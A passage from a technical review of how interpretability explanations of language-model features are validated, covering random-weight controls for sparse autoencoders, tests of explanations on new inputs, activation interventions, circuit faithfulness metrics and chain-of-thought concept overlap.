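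The scores also did not reflect large differences in SAE quality. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, very small SAEs reproduced the model's activations much less accurately than larger ones, yet their features had similar interpretability scores.

### Features that respond to one token

Token entropy, in the last column, did separate trained models from random ones. It measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest excerpts, then

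H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. The reported values are all below 1, probably because Heap and colleagues rescaled them, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

The difference appears in the second half of the model. The next table groups the same features by depth and combines the three variants with random weights.

| | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
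|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Noise-fed | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, all eight features from the trained model have an entropy above 0.41, while all 24 from models with random weights are below 0.16. But the trained model has a lower average fuzzing score in these layers. With so few features, that difference may be chance, though it would make sense if training produces features that respond to more varied text, because these are harder to describe.

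High entropy combined with a high score is more informative about learning than high entropy alone, which the noise-fed variant also has. Four of the 16 trained features have an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.8, and none of the other 64 features do. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but Heap and colleagues describe the same pattern in their full sample. One of the four is active on parts of famous people's names, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie". Its explanation, about segments of personal names, scores 0.90.

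Heap and colleagues warn that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a feature is. It can miss learned features that depend on context. For example, a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of 0, the same as a feature that is active on every "stop".

### True explanations of an untrained model

A random model can have features that are easy to explain correctly. In layer 24 of a Pythia model whose weights are all random, one feature is active on the word "vegetables". The explanation identifies that word and scores 0.96. It seems to describe correctly what makes the feature active.

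This is possible because random weights don't erase the input. Suppose a token's vector *x* is a mixture of a few underlying features *z*, combined by a matrix D:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying a mixture of a few features by random weights gives a mixture of the same features in new directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real models also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could even make word vectors easier to describe with a few features at a time. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

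Some high-scoring explanations of random models are worse than the one about vegetables. One feature in layer 16 of the same variant has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude", which scores 0.946. But in all five excerpts printed for it, the feature is active on the letters "cou", mostly in "couple". It may also respond to words of thanks elsewhere, but even then the explanation would leave out part of what activates it, and a reader couldn't tell this from the score.

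SAE researchers responded similarly to the first version of the work. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the result, participants quote a reply from Leo Gao, lead author of a 2024 paper on scaling SAEs. He blamed the evaluation method and said he would bet that features from random models are much worse than those from real ones. Another SAE researcher pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to explain, and that all the random features sampled in the paper's appendix were single-token features. The same researcher had found a feature in a trained model that tracks position in the text, and argued that a random model would not have one.

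The entropy results support these replies. But they don't justify relying on the average score, because they explain why it stays high without learning. Heap and colleagues now make a claim close to Gao's. Their paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and its current title is about the metrics. They also say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

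### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Experiments with random weights test whether the language model had to learn anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether the SAE has to learn the right features. They first trained four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features.

Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, yet they explained 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each token, recovered the true features much better. That advantage may be specific to the artificial data, because on a real language model, a normally trained TopK SAE did not clearly outperform versions with random parts.

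The true features in this experiment were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested each design at two settings on a benchmark with correlated features. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned one, which is 1 for a perfect match. JumpReLU, another of the designs, had an explained variance of 0.89 but an average similarity of only 0.50.

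The eight results ranked almost the same by explained variance as by recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.98. So a metric can be a good guide to which SAE recovers more features, even if a high value doesn't mean the SAE has recovered most of them.

### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model and made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. They compared normal SAEs with three baselines:

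- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- **Frozen Encoder:** random weights determine when each feature is active.

To compute the interpretability score, GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 features per SAE and predicted which of 100 sequences activated each one. Half of the sequences activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.50. The normal SAE averaged 0.90. The abstract gives 0.87 for the best baseline, and the main text gives 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

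Two other tests don't use explanations. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies texts. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact, for example the country that the model associates with Paris, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. These are the averages over three runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

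| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues support the claim that the baselines "match" normal SAEs with scores from two different baselines, and no single baseline does that well on both probing and causal editing. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for normal SAEs, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing, also against 0.72.

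The significance tests also count against the claim that SAEs with random parts generally match normal ones. Across two models and three layers, the normal SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because there were only three runs each. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that SAEs with random parts come surprisingly close.

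### How random the random parts are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because

0.8² + 0.6² = 1

In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAE can therefore move each direction much closer to a useful one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an almost exact match with a given true feature is practically impossible under the constraint, but their calculation doesn't rule out a partial match.

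With a tighter constraint, a minimum similarity of 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, still close to the normal SAE's 0.720. Even this constraint allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a new direction. The score fell to 0.55 with the Frozen Decoder, which allows no movement.

A score of 0.55 on causal editing is also only slightly better than an edit that did nothing would get. The score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others, so doing nothing would score about 0.5. Normal SAEs scored only 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama 3 8B. The baselines come close in those cases partly because the normal SAEs hardly succeed at the task.

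The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability because the encoder determines the activations that the scorer has to predict. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to respond to recognisable text. With a Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score fell sharply when activation patterns were random. The high score with the Soft-Frozen Decoder shows only that an SAE can have easily explained features without freely learning their directions.

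Some of the baselines' features look abstract, with explanations such as expressions about future events and deadlines, or words for kindness. This doesn't conflict with the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found, because the language model here was trained. Its activations contain information about such concepts, and even an SAE with random parts can capture some of it.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each metric separately. They say they are criticizing current evaluation, not rejecting SAEs. In one version of the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they go further and conclude that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the version on the ICML website, they conclude only that current metrics can't confirm that SAEs have learned meaningful features.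 Their experiments on real activations support the narrower conclusion better.

### From a high average to learned computation

Suppose a team reports an average fuzzing score of 0.85 for an SAE and concludes that the model learned the concepts in the explanations and uses them. The score supports the claim that the explanations help predict where the features are active. It does not show that the features reflect something the model learned, because Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights reach the same average.

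The features they print show how little a high score adds. How much a result should change the odds that a feature reflects learning depends on the ratio

P(high score | trained model) / P(high score | random weights)

Ten of the 16 trained features (63%) score above 0.8, compared with 37 of the 48 features from models with random weights (77%). The ratio of the two percentages is about 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the score carried no information, and with so few features, 0.8 is not clearly different from 1.

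The average also does not show that the SAE found the model's own units, given how well the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored. There is even less support for the claim that the model uses the concepts, because fuzzing does not intervene on the model.

Despite these objections, a team can still compare two explainers' average scores to see which better describes the same features, because both are tested on the same model and SAE. To show that its scores reflect what the model learned, a team needs to report the score for a version of the model with random weights, using an SAE trained and tested in the same way. Comparing features of similar entropy would make this control stricter, because a trained model could no longer match the random one just by having many features that respond to a single token.

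## Testing an explanation on new inputs and by intervention

A control with random weights tests a scoring method as a whole. To find out whether a particular explanation is true, researchers have to derive predictions from it and check them against the model. An explanation of what activates a feature predicts which new texts will activate it, and an explanation of what the feature does predicts how the model's output will change if someone alters the feature's activation.

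### Three hundred explanations with high scores

Huang and colleagues made the first direct test of this kind in 2023, on OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the explanation.

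The first set of sentences measures precision, here the share of strings fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64, so about a third of the strings that should have activated a neuron did not. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had linked to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists stayed inactive on "Stephen Hawking". The second set measures recall, the share of strings activating the neuron that fit the explanation. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the strings that activated a neuron were outside its explanation. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56.

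These explanations still did far better than explanations paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of 0.00. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero. Some of the unexplained strings may have activated the neuron only faintly, and OpenAI had claimed only to explain the strongest activations.

Some errors may come from the wording of the explanations. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from the test, but the score for a vague explanation still depends partly on how someone chose to read it. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

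The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. With 300 neurons, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so the two may be unrelated. But every neuron in the sample had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and restricting the range this way weakens correlations, so an explanation that scores 0.8 could still be better than one that scores 0.2. Even so, a high simulation score did not guarantee an accurate explanation, and among high-scoring explanations the exact score didn't help identify the accurate ones.

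### A half-wrong explanation with a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how an explanation can do well on simulation and badly on their test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. OpenAI calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five random ones. The error lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of them. If a share *n* of random excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

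1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a scorer that applies the explanation exactly gets a perfect score. The real chance is somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out the five strongest excerpts and texts that mention 2000 may well mention 2001 too.

In the direct test, the researchers write sentences for both years. Half of the strings that fit the explanation do not activate the neuron, so precision is always 0.5. Recall is 1 because the explanation covers everything that activates the neuron, and F1 is 0.67.

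Even a large random sample of text is a poor way to find rare exceptions to an explanation. Writing test inputs based on the explanation lets researchers test the model on those exceptions directly. This requires no access to the model's internals beyond the activation that the score already uses, so there is little reason to omit it.

### Writing new text from the explanation

Tests of this type have since become common. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes them as a complement to the standard score and cites examples for both neurons and SAE features. The tests vary considerably in strictness.

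Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, have a language model use an explanation to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word *stop*" would pass if one of the first five sentences contained "don't stop". The pass rate for wrong explanations also depends on the kind of feature. A neuron's activation is rarely zero, so a meaningless explanation of a neuron should pass about half the time. A meaningless explanation of an SAE feature should pass less often, because the feature's activation would often be zero on all ten sentences and a tie counts as a failure.

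*SAGE* (2025) uses a stricter measure, generative accuracy, which tests whether text written from the explanation reliably activates the feature. When He and colleagues calculated both measures for the same explanations, Neuronpedia's default explanations for one layer of Gemma 2 9B passed the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues 70% of the time but had a generative accuracy of only 28%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the explanations were much better than a reader who saw only the second.

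New text can also reach cases that a fixed sample misses. He and colleagues tested text about film titles with "Hates", and it activated a feature more strongly than anything Neuronpedia had recorded. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that they appeared never to be active. They guessed what might activate each feature from its effect on the output, then tried prompts built from those guesses. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, and 9% of those from SAEs trained on the model's feed-forward layers. About three quarters of the activated features responded to a prompt consisting of a start-of-text marker and one other token, which is hardly normal text, so these features may do little in ordinary use.

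*SAGE* presents generative accuracy as a test of "causal validity". This is right in a narrow sense, because the researchers choose the text and the text causes the activation. But generative accuracy is not evidence about what happens after the feature becomes active, because testing that requires changing the activation itself.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues made that change with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Take the explanation "years" and a model that can reliably complete "The year after Y is". The steps are:

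1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation, *z*.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to *z*.
3. Compare the new output with the source output.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. In symbols, the explanation is causally correct if

output(base, with the neuron set to z) = output(source)

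for every pair of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron may respond to years, but the model is not reading the year from it in this task.

The prompt about years only illustrates the method. For the experiments, the researchers chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. The researchers ranked neurons using GPT-4's explanations, a random order, or how closely each neuron's activation tracked tokens for the concept. They then intervened on groups ranging from the top 1% of neurons to all of them.

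Editing neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as editing neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than chance but still far worse than the measured activations.

In the third ranking, the 20% of first-layer neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Activation patterns were therefore a useful guide to causal effect in that layer, and the explanations were a poor guide partly because they described those patterns badly. This suggests a different cause from cases in which a model encodes information but does not use it.

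Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. They take this as a sign that neurons are the wrong unit to explain, because the model spreads a concept over many of them. A neuron that has no such effect in one task may still affect the model's behaviour in another, though each failure makes the explanation less credible.

### Amplifying a feature

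Swapping activations requires a task with a known answer for each concept, which is hard to arrange for thousands of features. Researchers usually instead amplify a feature while the model generates open-ended text, then check whether the text changes to match the explanation.

Puri and colleagues do this for the fourth of the scores in *FADE*, after clarity, responsiveness and purity. The model continues random pieces of text with the feature set to several different strengths, and a language model decides which continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share that do so with the feature switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any strength, then

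faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If 5% of continuations express the concept with the feature off and 21% do at the best strength, the score is (0.21 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.17. The average score for SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B was roughly the same. For neurons in that layer, the average was 0.01, even though their explanations had a higher average clarity (0.67 against 0.57).

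Part of the SAE features' apparent advantage over neurons may come from a stronger intervention. For neurons, the researchers multiplied the existing activation, which has very little effect if it is near zero. For SAE features, they started from the highest activation in their dataset.

The formula has its own upward bias because it uses the highest result across several strengths. Even if a feature does nothing, the share of continuations that express the concept will vary by chance, and the highest share will tend to be above R₀. Scoring each feature with another feature's explanation would show how large this bias is. Puri and colleagues also point out that the score misses features that suppress a concept and does not check whether text generated with the feature amplified still makes sense.

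Gur-Arieh and colleagues test an explanation by amplifying its feature and two random ones, and collecting 12 short texts for each, from openings such as "I think". A judge reads the explanation and picks the set of texts that matches it, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. This judge has the evidence it needs, because the explanation's claim is about the text the model writes.

For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, explanations written from activating text passed 49% of the time. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, the share *k* that it recognises follows from

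k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.49

which gives a *k* of about 0.24. So these explanations, which are of the standard kind, let the judge recognise the effect of only about a quarter of the features. Explanations written from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, which a program can calculate without running the model, passed 56.5% of the time, for a *k* of about 0.35. Explanations that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

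Paulo and colleagues avoid asking for a choice. Their intervention score is the average of

log P(explanation | text with the intervention) − log P(explanation | text without it)

where P is the probability that a language model gives the explanation after reading the text. A score of 2, in natural logarithms, means that the intervention typically makes the explanation about 7.4 times as probable. Their controls support the method. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones, with a clearer difference under stronger interventions.

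They also explain why such comparisons need interventions of equal strength. A strong enough intervention can make the model write one word regardless of the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. They therefore compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do the same.

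### How often the two sides disagree

An explanation can be right about what activates a feature and wrong about its effect, or the reverse. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often features have a clear role on both sides. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and calculate

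(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the best-placed token on the list, minus its value without the intervention. They did this for 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B.

Most features did not score high on both input and output. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. About 60% of all features had output scores below 0.01. These scores describe features, not explanations, but they indicate how often an explanation written from a feature's input or output side alone will omit the other.

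One feature has an input score of 0.82, because it is active on "primary", but an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. The explanation "the word *primary*" would fail a simple output test, since the text isn't about anything primary. But the model was behaving as if the previous word had been "primary", as we should expect if the explanation of the activation is correct. Another feature, for "contact", made the model write about "lenses". A failed output test can therefore mean that someone derived the wrong prediction from a true explanation.

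Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the explanations themselves. They read pairs of explanations for 100 features, one written from activating text and the other from promoted tokens:

| How the two explanations relate | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They say much the same | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output side is a more general version of the input side | 23% |
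| They have no clear connection | 13% |

One feature outside this table is active on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war, so it seems to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An explanation of either aspect alone would be true but would miss how the two fit together. The 13% is probably an underestimate for features in general, because it is based only on explanations that had passed both tests.

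Explanations that better describe what activates a feature don't necessarily better describe its effect on the output, and the reverse is also true. In tests by He and colleagues on two layers in each of three models, replacing Neuronpedia's default explanations, written by GPT-4o mini, with explanations by GPT-5 raised the pass rate by an average of 13 percentage points on the input test and 3 on the output test. In experiments by Puri and colleagues, giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 but left faithfulness at 0.16 to 0.17. Explanations written from promoted tokens had a lower clarity of 0.38 but the highest faithfulness, 0.29, compared with 0.21 for their usual method. Small differences in faithfulness should be treated with caution, because what appear to be the same explanations average 0.17 elsewhere in the paper.

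The slight negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing and intervention scores is consistent with these findings. Anyone claiming both kinds of accuracy has to test both. Liu and colleagues do so for their September 2026 system, which revises its explanations based on experimental results. Its input score on 100 features was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*, and its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for explanations based on a single round of amplification. The input and output scores aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but the gain in output score suggests that causal explanations are poor partly because researchers haven't looked for better ones.

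### Removing words from the input

An attribution can be tested without touching the inside of the model. The two checks that Sun describes, removing the credited words and keeping only those words, have standard names:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without the credited words)

sufficiency = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | credited words alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because the answer should survive when only the credited words remain. Suppose a model reads the review "The soup was cold and the waiter was dreadful" and has to say whether it is positive or negative. The invented probabilities are:

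| What the model reads | P(negative) |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.95 |
| Everything except "dreadful" | 0.85 |
| Everything except "cold" and "dreadful" | 0.50 |
| Only "dreadful" | 0.90 |
| Only "cold" and "dreadful" | 0.94 |

An attribution that credits only "dreadful" has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.05. One that credits both words has 0.45 and 0.01. The first scores poorly on comprehensiveness because "cold" is enough to keep the answer negative when "dreadful" is removed. The model did not ignore "dreadful", since the word alone takes the probability to 0.90, so the first attribution is incomplete rather than false.

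Longer lists of words also score better on both measures. An attribution that credits every word has a sufficiency of exactly 0, and its comprehensiveness is the full effect of deleting the whole review, so a fair comparison needs attributions with the same number of words. It also needs a baseline that deletes the same number of words at random, because a garbled review can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the review's meaning.

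The same procedure can test claims that a model ignored something. Bhatia and colleagues explained the tree-trunk error by saying that the model had not used the words "I am in a forest". If that is true, deleting those words should leave the probability of "Yes" almost unchanged. This test would require two runs of the model and no judges.

### Shared concepts in a chain of thought

Testing a chain of thought is harder, because the chain influences the answer whether or not it reports the model's real reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare a run in which the model answers a question directly with one in which it writes a chain of thought first. They keep only questions on which both runs give the same answer, and use an SAE to identify the features active in each run at the point where the model gives its answer.

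They then calculate two kinds of measure. The first is overlap, for example the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The second is the effect of ablation, meaning that they subtract the shared features from the direct run and see how much less probable the answer becomes:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Overlap was a poor stand-in for causal importance, since questions with high overlap were only slightly more likely to have a high Δp. Across five models and four sets of questions, the rank correlations between the two measures were weak or negligible, and some were negative in early layers. When the researchers split the questions at the median on both measures, 54% of those with high overlap also had a high Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the measures were unrelated, a lift of 1.08 (0.54 / 0.50).

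The shared features as a group had a large effect on the answer. Removing equally many features that were active in only one run changed almost nothing, even when the researchers matched the total size of the change. Keeping only the shared features was largely enough to reproduce the answer. But the amount of overlap on a particular question barely predicts how much the shared features affect that answer, so the two measures disagree in the sense that matters for validation.

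In one of their comparisons, removing the most strongly active features in the direct run had a slightly larger effect than removing the same number of shared features. Wang and colleagues stress how close the two effects are, given that the shared features were not selected for strength. A simpler explanation may be that strong features tend to be active in both runs, in which case a researcher could find the important ones without looking at the chain of thought. The control matched for size suggests that strength does not explain the whole effect, but it does not establish how much the chain of thought adds.

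Δp also measures faithfulness only in a loose sense, because the calculation uses the model's state after the chain and never compares the result with the words of the chain. A chain could leave out the decisive reason and still have a high Δp. In their case studies, the researchers found features that mattered to the answer but had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

The result also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the average over layers or the highest value from any layer. The average seems safer, since picking the highest of 30 or so noisy values will exaggerate the effect. The choice of SAE mattered less. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlations between Δp values from different SAEs were above 0.8.

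### What can go wrong with an intervention

An intervention can produce false positives and false negatives. False negatives most often occur because the model has more than one route to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. If both routes suffice, blocking only one will leave the answer unchanged. As with "cold" and "dreadful", researchers can avoid this by blocking both together, which requires knowing about both.

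Interventions that are too weak also produce false negatives. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how much features must be amplified before they affect the output. In one layer of a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features needed more than the largest amount tested, compared with 46% in a later layer. A test with a fixed strength would have recorded nearly half the features in that later layer as having no effect.

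Too strong a push can instead make the output too easy to match to an explanation. At a moderate strength, the "hair" feature that Arad and colleagues describe led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, the output was "hair hair hair". A judge would easily match that to an explanation about hair, but the model never writes like this on its own, so the match provides little evidence about the feature's normal role.

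Amplifying a feature shows only that it can influence the output, even when the result sounds natural. Removing the feature is a better test of whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the feature is one of the model's own units, since Korznikov and colleagues edited facts about as well with an SAE whose directions were partly random as with an ordinary one.

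Removal has a difficulty of its own, because researchers have to put something in place of what they remove. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much depends on that choice. They studied circuits, which are small parts of a model that supposedly do a given task by themselves. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and calculate

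faithfulness = (score of "Mary" − score of "John" in the circuit) / (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

Its discoverers had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with reasonable variations and got results that ranged from below 0% to well above 100%. These are some of the choices that mattered:

- **What to disable.** Replacing the whole output of a component affects every later component that reads it. Cutting single connections has fewer side effects, and it gave much higher scores.
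- **What to put in its place.** Setting activations to zero or adding noise can push the model into states that it never reaches normally. An average over other prompts, or an activation from one other prompt, is more natural. Averages gave higher scores than single prompts.
- **How to average.** Suppose the full model's difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

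An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and on many the circuit did not come close to matching the full model. A circuit that scored 0% on half the prompts and 200% on the rest would have a perfect average of 100%.

Interchange interventions avoid the worst of these problems by using an activation that the neuron actually takes on another prompt, but the resulting combination of activations can still be unnatural. If one neuron has its value for the year 2000 while thousands of others have theirs for 2023, the model is in a state that no prompt would produce, and its output may still match 2023.

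### Replies on behalf of interventions

Miller and colleagues take these results to mean that the variations often test different claims, rather than that a faithfulness score from an intervention is no more trustworthy than a judge's rating. They demonstrate this on a tiny model compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace the connection's activation with one from another input, the model's output doesn't change, so the connection seems not to belong to the circuit. If they set the activation to zero, the model fails, so the connection seems to belong.

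Both results are correct, but the first concerns what distinguishes one input from another, and the second concerns everything the task needs. In the sentence about John and Mary, setting activations to zero tests both how the model decides to write a name and how it picks which one, while using averages tests only how it picks the name. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which task they mean and to test a circuit in the same terms they used to describe it, for example by cutting connections if the claim is about connections. This leaves researchers less freedom to choose a method that gives a flattering result, but Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some remains, because many choices have no clearly correct option.

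When two interventions disagree, researchers can usually find out why with another experiment, such as blocking a second route, lowering the strength or removing random features of the same size, whereas a disagreement between two judges about a text leaves them nothing further to check. Several of the studies above ran such controls, which changed how much their results could support. The size of an effect from a single intervention deserves little trust until someone has varied the method. A difference in effect between the real feature and matched random ones is much harder to explain away if it persists across methods, and agreement between judges can't provide that evidence.

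## Testing a score where the right answer is known

An intervention tests one explanation at a time. To test a score itself, researchers can apply it to explanations they know to be true or false and check whether the true ones score higher. This avoids the main weakness of validation by ratings, which is that nobody knows how accurate the ratings are. But researchers rarely know how a real model works, so they have to find or build cases where they do.

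### The procedure and a small example

1. Find or build a feature, function or model whose right explanation is known, and check that it works as intended.
2. Write several explanations of it: true, partly true, plausible but false, and irrelevant.
3. Score them all in the way the score is normally calculated.
4. Count how often the true explanation scores higher than each of the other kinds, and report the counts separately.

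Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example that suits this procedure. A neuron is active only on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. As before, recall falls when an explanation is too narrow, and precision falls when it is too broad. Intersection over union (IoU) falls in both cases. It is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both. The last two rows are additions to their example.

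| Explanation | Kind | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | True | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs | Partly true, too narrow | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Animals | Partly true, too broad | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Animals with paws | Plausible but false | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pink things | Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only IoU ranks the true explanation first without a tie. But it ranks the false explanation about paws above the partly true one about dogs, because the bear is the only image on which the paws explanation is wrong. Adding images of a wolf and a lion would lower the IoU for paws to 0.50, below the 0.67 for dogs. A good test set therefore needs inputs for which the competing explanations make different predictions.

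All three measures reject "pink things". A test that uses only irrelevant explanations, such as Chen's shuffled ones, could not have distinguished between these measures.

### Damaged labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the two partly true cases into general tests. They start with a neuron and labels for which inputs contain the right concept. In the missing-labels test, they randomly delete half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they randomly add positive labels until there are twice as many, to imitate an explanation that is too broad.

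A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons, among both real neurons and idealised ones that match a concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

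| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Ratings against the strongest examples |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Tests on text written from the explanation |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Detection |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Detection |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Simulation |
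| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% | |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | The direct test by Huang and colleagues |

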